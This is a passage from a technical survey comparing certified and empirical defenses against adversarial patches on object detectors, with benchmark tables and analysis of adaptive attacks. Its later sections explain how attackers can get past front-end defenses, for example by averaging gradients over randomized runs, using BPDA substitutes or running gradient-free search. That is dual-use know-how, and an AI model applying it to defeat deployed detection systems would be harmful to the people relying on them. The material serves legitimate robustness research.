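
The 121 runs produce many duplicate boxes, and merging them is risky because the attacker controls some of them. ObjectSeeker discards a box detected in a masked image if more than a share τ of its area (0.6 by default) lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. It then groups the remaining boxes and replaces each group with one box that contains the whole group.

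The proof has to show that a good box can't disappear in this process without leaving something useful behind. Let *G* be the object's true box and *B* a box that the detector reports on a masked image without the patch. If ObjectSeeker keeps *B*, merging can only enlarge it, so the result still covers at least as much of the object. If it discards *B*, some box *A* from the original image covers more than τ|*B*| of it, where |*B*| is the area of *B*. At most |*B* \ *G*| of that overlap, the part of *B* outside the object, can be off the object. So

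$$\frac{|G\cap A|}{|G|}>\frac{\tau|B|-|B\setminus G|}{|G|}$$

In the example, suppose the bus is 200 pixels high and *B* fits its visible right side exactly. Then |*G*| is 50,000, |*B*| is 24,000, and the bound is 0.6 × 24,000/50,000 = 0.288. The output is certain to include a box labeled "bus" that covers more than 28.8% of the bus.

Xiang and colleagues count an object as certified if, for every allowed patch location, at least one patch-free masked image gives a bound above a threshold *T*. They set *T* to 0 by default, so a box only has to cover some part of the object. This is much weaker than the usual test of a correct box, since a box around the entire image would pass. A stricter variant of ObjectSeeker certifies an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. With the detector YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO.

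### How many objects the proofs cover

Both papers report certified recall, the share of all objects in the test images for which the proof succeeds. They report it separately for patches that are far from the object, close to it, or over it, though they define these categories slightly differently. The DetectorGuard figures below come from its original paper, and the ObjectSeeker figures include a guarantee on the class label.

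| Defense | Detector | Images | Patch area | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | YOLOv4 | VOC | 0.6% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| DetectorGuard | YOLOv4 | COCO | 0.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| ObjectSeeker | YOLOR | VOC | 1% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| ObjectSeeker | YOLOR | COCO | 1% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker certifies far more than DetectorGuard, even against a larger patch. When Xiang and colleagues ran DetectorGuard with YOLOR and the 1% patch, its rates on VOC rose to 32.7%, 25.1% and 12.0%, still below ObjectSeeker's. On clean images, ObjectSeeker lowered YOLOR's AP50 from 94.3 to 92.9 on VOC and from 70.3 to 69.3 on COCO.

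The last column applies to a patch worn on the chest. Its rates are low partly because a single bad location is enough to lose the certificate, and partly because many objects are small. On COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the 1% patch, so a patch could cover them completely and no defense could help. DetectorGuard certified larger objects much more often, including about 60% of the dogs on VOC against a close patch.

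ObjectSeeker's rates for far and close patches barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, while the rate for patches over the object fell. This is good evidence that masking cuts off the long-range influence of a patch in a corner. Masking helps much less when the patch partly hides the object.

These defenses take a lot of computation. Xiang and colleagues got ObjectSeeker down to 40 milliseconds per VOC image, but only with eight GPUs and other optimizations. DetectorGuard certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when the time limit was below about 20 times the plain detector's running time. Two patches are harder to handle than one because the masks have to remove both at once. On 200 VOC images with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, ObjectSeeker combined its masks in pairs and certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when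 they were close to it, and 5.1% when they were over it. These tests checked only a sample of the possible patch locations.

These percentages describe test images whose objects and clean pixels the researchers already know. ObjectSeeker runs without knowing the patch's size or the true boxes, but the certification procedure needs both, so an operator can't certify a new camera image. Work on image classifiers has started to address a related problem. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that earlier certificates based on masking always fail on an image that already carries a successful patch. Their method certifies some of these images, with 35.1% certified accuracy on patched ImageNet photographs at a patch size of 16 pixels.

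### Why a measured score is not a certified one

In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues compared both certified defenses with removal front-ends and Ad-YOLO. The table gives some of the person AP50 scores under T-SEA, an attack that targets only the detector.

| Defense | One patch, YOLOv3 | One patch, Faster R-CNN | Two patches, YOLOv3 | Two patches, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 43.67 | 29.83 | 41.04 |
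| SAC | 61.92 | 67.35 | 58.51 | 65.62 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 70.63 | 68.32 | 70.04 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 71.45 | 68.91 | 71.03 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 84.74 | 80.24 | 81.31 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.92 | 85.23 | 84.14 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 86.12 | 84.04 | 83.57 |

NutNet, which masks blocks that its autoencoder reconstructs badly, beats ObjectSeeker by 18 points with one patch on YOLOv3, but this doesn't mean it is safer against a determined attacker. A test with one attack gives only an upper bound on a defense's worst-case performance, because some other patch might do more damage. ObjectSeeker also has a certified rate, which is a lower bound because the proof can fail for an object that no real patch could hide. NutNet has no certified rate, so its worst-case performance could be anywhere from zero to its measured score.

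ObjectSeeker's AP50 of 69.16 is not a certified figure either. It isn't directly comparable to the 18.0% certified on VOC for a patch over the object, because the detectors, images, patches and metrics all differ. A detection needs a close-fitting box to count toward AP50, and false boxes lower the score, while any overlap is enough for the certificate and false boxes don't affect it.

This difference in scoring may also explain part of the certified defenses' deficit. When ObjectSeeker merges boxes from several masked images, the merged box can be too large or too small to count as correct at an IoU of 0.5, even though it would satisfy the proof. DetectorGuard's score is harder to interpret because the system returns either the ordinary detector's boxes or an alert, and never adds a box that the detector missed. The rise from 32.20 to 68.50 therefore presumably depends on how Zheng and colleagues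 scored the alerts, and doesn't mean that the system located the hidden people.

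## A common benchmark with patches that ignore the defense

Designers' scores for the same front-end can differ by tens of points, partly because each group chose its own patches and placement. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defenses using the same patches and placement for each. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors, and published a dataset, APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation), with 94 different patches and 94,000 images. In their main tests, the patches target only the detector. The best front-ends gain about 45 points in these tests, so the large gains designers reported mostly hold when the attacker ignores the defense.

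### How the benchmark works

Eight of the attacks produced one patch for each of the 11 detectors, for 88 patches, and the other five supplied six more. The eight main attacks overlap a good deal. According to the supplement by Zheng and colleagues, three are T-SEA with different optimizers, and two are versions of the adversarial texture attack by Hu and colleagues. The remaining three are AdvPatch and two naturalistic attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, which both produce pictures of dogs.

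The attacks differ in detail, but the hiding attacks all follow Thys and colleagues in producing a universal patch that lowers the detector's confidence. Zheng and colleagues call this a white-box, worst-case setting because they test each patch on the detector it targets, but the patches are optimized without the defensive front-end, so this isn't the worst case for a defended system.

For the hiding attacks, the benchmark uses 1,000 photographs of people from the Inria and COCO test sets, scaled or padded to 416 × 416 pixels, with the patch pasted onto every person. It stores the results as lossless PNG files, which may help PAD by preserving any difference in compression between the patch and the photograph.

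Some of the defenses differ from the originals. The published code for DIFFender was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues rebuilt parts of it from the paper. DIFFender's low score is therefore weak evidence about the original. LGS's darkening didn't remove smooth patches well enough, so they applied the same fill as for the other defenses.

### Scores, clean images and speed

The table gives person AP50 for hiding attacks and clean images. The worst score is for the attack and detector combination that hurt the defense most. Zmask masks pixels that cause unusually strong activity inside the network.

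| Defense | Mean under attack | Worst under attack | Clean | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | not reported | 92.70 | – |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12.2 s |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 417 ms |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 44 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 62 ms |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 832 ms |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 459 ms |
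| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | about 30 s |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 71 ms |

On YOLOv3 alone, PAD averages 86.7 and NutNet 85.4, close to the 85.8 and 83.7 that their designers reported for AdvPatch on the same detector. LGS averages 85.1, far above the 60.2 and 45.0 it scored when designers of other defenses used it for comparison. The new fill probably explains much of this difference, though the mix of patches also differs.

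SAC does worse on this benchmark than in tests by its designers, Liu and colleagues. The attacks lower the undefended detectors' scores by 62 points on average, and SAC recovers 30 of them, or 49%. In the designers' COCO test, it recovered 88% of the loss from a 100 × 100 patch. Some of the difference comes from placement, because the benchmark puts a patch on every person, hiding part of each, while Liu and colleagues placed one patch at random. The benchmark's tables don't include results with a perfect mask, which would show how much of the difference placement explains. But NutNet's score shows that a defense could have recovered at least 15 of the points SAC missed.

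NutNet ranks first by only 0.6 points over NAPGuard, and NAPGuard does better on five of the 11 detectors. On YOLOv7, NutNet scores 63.7, below the 65.1 that the detector scores with no defense. NutNet's false alarms are a likely cause, because they cut YOLOv7's clean AP50 from 95.6 to 87.2.

Clean accuracy matters a lot to an operator who rarely faces an attack. NAPGuard beats NutNet by 3.3 points on clean images. If we weight the clean and patched scores by how common each kind of image is, NutNet comes out ahead only when at least about 85% of the images carry patches. But NutNet's worst score is nine points higher than NAPGuard's, and it takes less than a sixth of the time. PAD's accuracy is similar to both, but it takes half a minute per image, which is far too slow for live video.

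SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, which were all trained on example patches, have almost no effect on clean images. The other methods lower clean AP50 by 1.3 to 6.2 points.

### Finding patches and recovering people

NAPGuard's masks match the true patches best by a wide margin, and NutNet's are average. Yet NutNet has the higher mean AP50 and the lowest attack success rate of all the defenses. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rank defenses by how accurately they find patches. The small gap between the two defenses is weak evidence for that, but the results for individual attacks support it much better. Each cell below gives the gain in AP50, followed by the mask's IoU with the true patch in percent. TC-EGA is one of the two texture attacks.

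| Attack (undefended AP50) | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (36.6) | 12.2 / 21.2 | 19.7 / 22.4 | 42.6 / 77.2 | 37.0 / 23.9 | 31.5 / 18.1 |
| TC-EGA (44.4) | 14.3 / 31.8 | 19.9 / 35.9 | 23.8 / 49.2 | 28.4 / 21.4 | 35.8 / 43.8 |
| AdvPatch (33.9) | 18.5 / 20.9 | 23.5 / 17.9 | 40.5 / 65.2 | 34.5 / 21.4 | 38.4 / 20.8 |
| GNAP (73.5) | 0.0 / 0.1 | 2.0 / 4.6 | 7.8 / 10.6 | 9.7 / 25.5 | 7.0 / 38.9 |
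| DM-NAP (71.2) | 0.2 / 1.3 | 0.9 / 1.8 | 2.8 / 35.0 | 13.4 / 18.6 | 10.1 / 13.0 |

(These scores must cover a different subset of the tests from the overall means. The five undefended scores add up to 260, but eight attacks with a mean of 30.74 would add up to only 246.)

Against AdvPatch, the masks of SAC, PAD and NutNet all have an IoU of about 21%, but NutNet's gain is twice SAC's. IoU penalizes missed pixels and extra pixels in the same way, although they affect the detector very differently. For a patch of 2,000 pixels, a mask that covers 420 of them and nothing else has an IoU of 21% and leaves most of the patch in the image. A mask of 9,500 pixels that contains the whole patch has the same IoU, but it removes the attack along with some background.

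In the examples shown, SAC makes the first kind of error and PAD the second. Ma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in example photographs from APRICOT, where NutNet found every patch but also masked harmless regions, while SAC missed most patches.

To spot defenses that mask too much, Zheng and colleagues suggest computing IoU both over the pooled pixels of all images and as an average of per-image scores. They take a pooled score below the average as a sign that the defense marks large areas of background. This check isn't reliable, because NutNet's pooled score is above its average, like SAC's, even though NutNet tends to mistake background for patches, according to the supplement.

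### Patch size, shape and purpose

Defenses marked larger patches more accurately, but person AP still fell as the patches grew. This fits the gray-square test by Lin and colleagues, in which the largest patches hid most people even after perfect removal.

In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues also test patches of other shapes, and they attribute NAPGuard's lower scores on irregular ones to its rectangular boxes. The scores hardly support this explanation. NAPGuard scored 78.5 against square patches, 75.5 against circular ones and 74.1 against dog-shaped ones. Its worst score by far was 52.2 against AdvCloak, whose patch is a rectangle that a box could fit exactly. The attacks also differ in strength, and the table gives no undefended scores, so it is weak evidence about the effect of shape.

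The fill made less difference than the localizer. Black did better than gray, and inpainting helped some defenses and hurt others.

One appearing patch, made for YOLOv2, was tested on six detectors. Without a defense, the AP50 of the false person was as high as 35.4. PAD and NutNet removed every false person, but Ad-YOLO increased the AP50 on five of the six detectors, apparently because it classified the patch as a person instead of a patch.

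### Why naturalistic patches get through

No defense gains more than 14 points against GNAP and DM-NAP, partly because these patches do much less harm. They lower the clean score of about 93 by only about 20 points, compared with 48 to 59 for the other three attacks, so a defense has less to recover. Zheng and colleagues instead take the small gains as a sign that naturalistic patches evade most defenses.

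PAD recovers 50% and 62% of that loss against the two naturalistic attacks and 59% to 66% against the others, so it handles both kinds about equally well. NutNet recovers 37% to 47% against the naturalistic attacks, compared with 56% to 74% against the others. SAC recovers 1% or less against the naturalistic attacks, compared with 22% to 31% against the others.

Mask IoU is a more direct test of evasion because it doesn't depend on how much harm the patch does. PAD's IoU is about the same for both kinds of patch, and NutNet's varies without a clear link to how natural the patch looks. SAC and Ad-YOLO miss the naturalistic dog pictures almost entirely, and NAPGuard finds much less of them than of the abstract patches. Only these three defenses learned from example patches.

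Wu and colleagues blame the fine detail of naturalistic patches, while Zheng and colleagues think the defenses simply hadn't trained on anything similar. To test this, Zheng and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that an image-recognition network computes for them:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

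Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each set's features, and a smaller distance means the sets are more alike. For patches made against Faster R-CNN and DDETR, a transformer-based detector, the distances between the three abstract attacks ranged from 57 to 97. The distances between abstract and naturalistic attacks were larger, from 107 to 173.

YOLOv2 offers a better test because the distances between patches there don't follow their appearance. TC-EGA's abstract patch was 163 from T-SEA's, while GNAP's dog patch was only 90 from it. T-SEA patches made up over 90% of NAPGuard's training images, so if distance from familiar patches matters, NAPGuard should struggle with TC-EGA. As expected, person AP50 with NAPGuard was lower under TC-EGA (47.5) than under T-SEA (72.9). The supplement lists TC-EGA and DM-NAP, but not GNAP, as NAPGuard's weak points on this detector.

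The explanation works less well for defenses such as NutNet, which compare a region with ordinary images instead of with known patches. For Faster R-CNN, the naturalistic patches were farther from clean images (156 and 159) than the abstract ones (91 to 127). By this measure, NutNet should find naturalistic patches more easily.

Frequencies could still play some part. The histograms that Zheng and colleagues compared show how strong each frequency is but not where in the image it occurs, and Wu and colleagues' theory is about how well the patch blends into its surroundings. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* also suggests that focusing on the finest detail is too narrow. It split images into six frequency bands, from fine to coarse, and found that AdvPatch was stronger than ordinary image regions in the five finest, but it didn't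 make this comparison for naturalistic patches.

### Retraining on a wider range of patches

If the training patches are the problem, a more varied set should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on 60% of APDE and tested them on the rest, leaving AdvCloak and AdvTshirt out of the training data. These are the person AP50 scores before and after:

| Attack | In the training data? | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
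|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Yes | 51.8 → 71.6 | 66.6 → 72.5 | 83.6 → 86.3 |
| TC-EGA | Yes | 58.2 → 71.4 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 68.5 → 85.3 |
| AdvPatch | Yes | 56.5 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 72.1 | 78.5 → 85.1 |
| GNAP | Yes | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
| DM-NAP | Yes | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
| AdvCloak | No | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt | No | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

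The average gain over all 21 cases is 15.09 points. It is 9.6 points on the attacks in the training data and 28.7 on the two attacks left out of it, where the original scores were much lower. SAC's gain on AdvCloak alone contributes 3.2 of the 15.09 points.

The gains on the first five attacks are not strong evidence of generalization. The size of the split is consistent with dividing the 1,000 photographs into 600 and 400, with every patch in both parts, so the retraining data probably included the test patches on other people. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt are a fairer test, though they target YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which the training attacks also targeted.

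Liu and colleagues trained the first version of SAC on 50,000 images, nearly as many as the 56,400 in APDE's training part, so a lack of images can't explain its score of 4.17. The patches in those images are a more likely explanation, since they were all 100 × 100 squares made without any constraint on appearance. Training on GAP, the smaller dataset by Wu and colleagues with at most 25 patches, raised SAC to 63.2 on AdvCloak, which is most of the improvement achieved with APDE. APDE's larger variety mattered more on AdvTshirt, where SAC scored 64.5 with APDE and 45.1 with GAP.

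More training data doesn't always help. Zheng and colleagues also retrained NAPGuard on APRICOT's roughly 1,000 photographs, and its score on AdvCloak fell from 52.2 to 43.9. APRICOT's patches were designed to make detectors report objects that aren't there, so training on them may do little to help a localizer find patches that hide people.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, found a similar weakness in the simpler task of telling patched images from clean ones. Their best classifiers were about 99% accurate on patches they had trained on, but averaged at most 80% on new ones.

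The retraining scores all come from patches made to fool only the detector, so they don't show whether the retrained SAC keeps the resistance to adaptive attacks that Liu and colleagues got from self adversarial training.

### Photographs with smaller people

APDE varies the patches much more than the photographs, which are all small and come from two collections. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested NAPGuard and PAD on driving datasets with images at least 1,200 pixels wide, where pedestrians take up much less of the frame. Its patches were also designed without taking the defenses into account.

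NAPGuard found the patches on Inria with an AP50 of 99.5. On four driving datasets, its AP50 was between 42.9 and 58.2 because it often missed the patch or drew too small a box around it. NAPGuard could recognize these patches on Inria, so the drop must come from the images.

For PAD, the paper reports the share of images in which the detector completely missed at least one person. PAD reduced this share from 23.3% to 18.0% on Inria. On the driving datasets, it made little difference or did harm. The share rose from 38.4% to 50.7% on KITTI, one of these datasets. PAD often failed to find the small patches in the driving datasets, and sometimes masked buildings behind the pedestrians instead.

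## Tests by other researchers with attacks that know the defense

The common benchmark's main tests use patches made without taking the defense into account. Two groups have also optimized patches against front-ends that other people designed. In tests by the group that published exact scores, the best front-end recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and several recovered almost none. The attacker's knowledge of the defense doesn't fully explain these results, because some front-ends did just as badly against patches made without that knowledge.

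### Scores on Inria

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO and attacked it on Inria with AdvPatch, the method of Thys and colleagues. For each defense, they ran an adaptive version of the attack, with full knowledge of the defense and the detector. EPGF, which earlier sections did not cover, locates patches by combining an entropy map with a map of the regions that most influence the network's output. These are the person AP50 scores:

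| Defense | Clean | Adaptive AdvPatch | Gain over no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | – |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | −13.2 |
| PatchZero | 96.2 | 38.5 | 1.2 |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0 | 39.0 | 1.7 |
| EPGF | 95.1 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 9.7 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 19.8 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 27.1 |

The patch lowers the undefended detector's score by 58.9 points. Jedi recovers 46% of that loss and SAC recovers 34%, whereas SAC recovered 86% of the loss in its designers' adaptive test on COCO with a 100 × 100 patch. Li and colleagues call SAC the best of the defenses that don't use adversarial training, but Jedi scores seven points higher in their table, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

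FNC limits abnormally strong activations inside the detector and removes nothing from the image. It scored 53.0, higher than every front-end in the table except SAC and Jedi.

LGS did worse than no defense. It hardly affects clean images, so the most likely reason is that the attack on LGS happened to find a more damaging patch than the attack on the undefended detector did. If so, 37.3 isn't the undefended detector's worst case. Li and colleagues report one score per defense and no variation between runs, so the small gains from PatchZero and Ad-YOLO could easily be noise.

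Li and colleagues ran these tests to compare the front-ends with their own adversarially trained detector, so they had an interest in the front-ends scoring low. This matters less than it would in a test of their own defense, because if a patch defeats a faithful copy of a front-end, the front-end is vulnerable to that patch whatever the tester's motive. However, some of the copies they tested may not have been faithful.

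### Official weights and rebuilt defenses

Li and colleagues used the official trained weights for SAC and NAPGuard and ran the designers' Matlab code for Jedi. They found no released code for LGS, PatchZero or Ad-YOLO and rebuilt all three from the papers.

PatchZero's score is therefore hard to interpret. Its designers trained the localizer in two stages against an adaptive attack, and a copy that benefited less from this training would be easier to attack. Li and colleagues report only adaptive scores, not a score under ordinary patches aimed at the detector alone, which would have shown whether their copy could find patches at all. The patches may also have differed, because Xu and colleagues limited pixel changes to 0.3 of the full range in their detection test.

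In their copy of Ad-YOLO, Li and colleagues replaced YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN. The copy scores 6.2 points less than the plain detector on clean Inria images, while the original lost 1.2. The copy is evidently a weaker detector even without an attack, so its score of 39.0 is poor evidence about the design of Ji and colleagues.

The scores for SAC and NAPGuard don't have this problem.

### How much of the drop comes from the attacker's knowledge

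Zheng and colleagues tested five of the same defenses on Faster R-CNN with patches that ignored them. The undefended detector scored 46.4 on average in that test and 96.9 on clean images. Comparing the share of lost AP50 that each defense recovered gives a rough idea of what the attacker gains by knowing about it:

| Defense | Detector-only patches, Zheng and colleagues | Adaptive patches, Li and colleagues |
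|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 78% | 16% |
| LGS | 68% | below zero |
| Ad-YOLO | 52% | 3% |
| Jedi | 43% | 46% |
| SAC | 38% | 34% |

The comparison is only approximate, because the detector-only column averages eight attacks, including two with naturalistic patches, on photographs from Inria and COCO. Zheng and colleagues also implemented LGS and Ad-YOLO differently from the other group, giving LGS a stronger fill and turning Ad-YOLO's patch boxes into masks.

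Still, NAPGuard's drop is too large to attribute to such differences. It had trained only on patches that weren't designed to evade patch detectors, and an attacker who took it into account removed most of its benefit. SAC's segmenter had the same weakness before its self adversarial training.

The adaptive attack reduced recovery by SAC and Jedi almost not at all, but both had recovered only about 40% without it. Most of the gap between this result for SAC and the one its designers reported is therefore present even when the attacker knows nothing about the defense.

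*AntiStyler* (2026) supports this with another set of detector-only patches. In each COCO image, it placed one patch on the object that the detector was most confident about, then ran the public code of several defenses. Averaged over three attacks on Faster R-CNN, mAP rose from 20.6 without a defense to 33.0 with PAD, 31.7 with NAPGuard, 29.9 with SAC, 28.0 with NutNet and 23.7 with DIFFender. On clean images, mAP was 48.9. *AntiStyler* introduces a competing defense and uses adaptive attacks only against that defense.

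One of the three attacks was PGD. Liu and colleagues had also tested SAC against PGD, on the same dataset and type of detector and with one patch per image. SAC recovered 88% of the loss in their detector-only test and 56% in *AntiStyler*. The tests differ mainly in the patch's position and size. Liu and colleagues placed the patch at random and trained SAC mostly on 100 × 100 squares. In *AntiStyler*, the patch covers part of an object, measures 30% to 50% of the shorter side of the object's box, and is sometimes round. On a person 60 pixels wide, the patch would be 18 to 30 pixels across, which is near or below the smallest size on SAC's list.

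### One patch per image and one per person

Liu and colleagues pasted one patch into each image, while Li and colleagues allowed one in every bounding box and Zheng and colleagues put one on every labeled person. The additional patches make detection harder even with perfect removal, because the fill that replaces them hides part of each person, but the effect is small at the standard patch size. When Lin and colleagues covered such patches exactly with gray squares, YOLOv2 scored 79.8 on Inria, five points below its clean score. If Faster R-CNN behaves similarly, occlusion accounts for only a small part of the 39-point gap between SAC's clean and attacked scores.

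Several patches may cause SAC a more specific problem. Its shape completion keeps an *s* × *s* square if the square differs from the segmenter's mask by at most γ*s*² pixels. With *F* marked pixels in the whole image and *N* of them inside the square, this condition is

$$s^2+F-2N\le\gamma s^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2N\ge F+(1-\gamma)s^2$$

γ never reaches 1 during the search, so the right-hand side is always greater than *F*. A square can therefore enter the final mask only if it contains more than half of the image's marked pixels.

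Suppose two people stand well apart, each wearing a 100 × 100 patch, and the segmenter finds both patches perfectly. Each patch contains exactly half of the marked pixels, so no square qualifies. The completed mask is empty, and both patches reach the detector. If one patch is larger, shape completion can cover it but will miss the smaller one.

SAC doesn't seem to fail this badly in practice. When Zheng and colleagues increased the number of detector-only patches from one to three, SAC's gain on YOLOv3 stayed between 28.7 and 30.2 points. The code they ran may add the segmenter's mask to the completed one, an option that Liu and colleagues describe for patches of unknown shape. The defense would then still work, but shape completion would contribute little.

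The attack by Li and colleagues should have been weaker than the one by Liu and colleagues in one respect. AdvPatch optimizes one universal patch, while Liu and colleagues optimized a new patch for every image and location. Optimizing each patch separately is stronger only if the optimizer finds the best patch in each case, and the results Liu and colleagues report for different patch sizes suggest that it didn't.

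### Which substitute gradient is stronger

Liu and colleagues, who designed SAC, used the straight-through estimator, which treats the derivative of the hard threshold as 1. Xu and colleagues, who designed PatchZero, used a sigmoid instead. They believe the straight-through estimator is weaker, but they didn't compare the two.

Whether they are right depends on how steep the sigmoid is, which they don't specify. Let *p* be the localizer's probability that a pixel belongs to a patch, and let σ be the sigmoid. The substitute derivatives at four values of *p* are:

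| Substitute for the threshold | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| σ(*p* − 0.5) | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.240 | 0.236 |
| σ(20(*p* − 0.5)) | 5.0 | 0.35 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The gentle sigmoid is almost the same as the straight-through estimator divided by four. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the two would produce nearly identical attacks on a patch that the localizer has fully marked. (On a partly marked patch, the factor of four would shift the balance between attacking the localizer and attacking the detector.)

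The steep sigmoid is closer to the real threshold and concentrates the attack on pixels whose label is about to flip, which helps when many pixels are near 0.5. But a good localizer is confident about most pixels in a patch, and for those the steep sigmoid gives the attacker almost no gradient, while the straight-through estimator still provides one. Neither choice is always better, so a careful tester would try both and keep the more damaging patch.

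Liu and colleagues did try alternatives for shape completion, where they had specific doubts about their own method. A pixel enters the final mask if at least one kept square covers it. For squares 100 pixels wide, up to 10,000 positions could cover a given pixel, and the straight-through estimator spreads the gradient over all of them, including squares that the algorithm never kept. They wanted to send it only to the squares responsible. So they replaced the count of kept squares *m<sub>k</sub>* (each 0 or 1) with

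$$\frac{1}{C}\log\sum_k e^{C m_k},\qquad C=10\log 100\approx 46$$

This approximation is close to 1 if any square was kept and close to 0 otherwise, and its derivative is large only for kept squares. The attack still did less damage than the straight-through version. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because they also used the approximation in the forward pass, so the optimizer attacked a slightly different defense from the real one.

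Their other alternative passed gradients through the search over γ. It usually lowered SAC's mAP less than the simpler attack did, and its largest advantage in any setting they tried was 0.9 points.

These experiments answer part of the criticism by Xu and colleagues, because the simplest substitute beat two that seemed better in theory. But neither alternative changed the threshold on the segmenter's output, which is the step Xu and colleagues had in mind. Li and colleagues cite the work on BPDA but don't describe the substitute they used for each front-end. If those substitutes were poor, the true worst-case scores would be lower than those in their table.

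### The benchmark's adaptive attacks

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the defenses in their benchmark. They published the results as a chart, without listing the scores in the paper or its supplement. They describe SAC as easy to bypass, PAD as largely unaffected, and Jedi, Zmask and DIFFender as more resistant than most. NutNet, which ranked first against patches that target only the detector, is more susceptible than DIFFender.

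According to the supplement, the attacks came from different places:

| Defense | Adaptive attack used by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|
| SAC, Jedi, Zmask, DIFFender, NutNet | The attack in the designers' own paper |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | The patch detector's output added to the loss |
| PAD | A constraint that keeps the patch consistent with its surroundings |
| LGS | A penalty on abrupt changes within the patch |

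For the defenses in the first row, the test is only partly independent. It uses new patches, images and detectors but reuses the designers' attack, including any flaw in it. For example, if the color-merging attack by Tarchoun and colleagues was too crude to beat Jedi in their own tests, repeating it shows little about whether Jedi would withstand a better attack.

A successful attack is more informative than a failed one. The designers' attack on SAC lowered its score by about one point on COCO, but a copy of that attack bypassed SAC easily in the benchmark. Both tests nominally used the same defense and gradient substitute, but the benchmark used different detectors and put a patch on every person. The easy bypass also seems to conflict with the test by Li and colleagues, where SAC recovered 34% and only Jedi did better. Without scores for the benchmark's attacks, it's impossible to tell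 whether the two groups measured different damage or described similar damage differently.

### When a defense is hard to differentiate

Zheng and colleagues conclude that complex or random front-ends are relatively robust. PAD relies on the segmentation network SAM, and they write that this makes an attack difficult to optimize. DIFFender's diffusion model adds random noise on every run, which disturbs the gradients.

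Both are reasons why an attack might fail even if the defense is not secure. Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients, and most of the classifier defenses they examined depended on it. Tramèr and colleagues later showed that attacks tuned to a particular defense often succeed where the designers' own attack had failed. Testers should therefore examine a defense that is difficult to differentiate more closely before they call it robust.

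With DIFFender, the attacker can run the defense *k* times on the same patch and average the gradients:

$$\bar q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_P\,\mathcal{L}\big(h(g_{r_i}(A(x,l,P))),\,y\big)$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the random noise in run *i*. The random part of the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, so 100 runs leave a tenth of it. Patch attackers already average over random rotations and scalings in the same way. The obstacle is time, since Zheng and colleagues measured 12.2 seconds per image for DIFFender. At that speed, 200 steps with 20 runs each would take about 14 hours for one image, not counting the time to compute gradients. That is a serious obstacle for someone testing ten defenses on 11 detectors, but much less of one for an attacker who needs only one good patch and can print it repeatedly.

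PAD is slower still, at 32 seconds per image. Gradients do pass through SAM's layers, because it is a neural network trained by gradient descent, although Zheng and colleagues describe its gradients as untraceable. The steps that select regions and the thresholds that decide which ones to blacken do obstruct gradients, but BPDA was designed for such steps. An attacker could also do without gradients by making random changes to the patch and keeping those that hide the person. Ten thousand trials on a single image would take under four days on one machine.

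Zheng and colleagues required the patch to match its surroundings instead of trying any of this. Their test assumes, as Jing and colleagues did, that only such a patch could evade PAD, so it can't refute that assumption. A patch that matches much less closely might also evade PAD. Zheng and colleagues also report no score for an undefended detector facing the constrained patches. If those patches were nearly harmless, PAD would appear robust even if it missed every one.

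DIFFender recovered only about 40% of the lost accuracy even against the benchmark's patches, which target only the detector, so an attacker has little reason to adapt to it. This is another reason its resistance is weaker evidence of robustness.

### Cues that a patch may need

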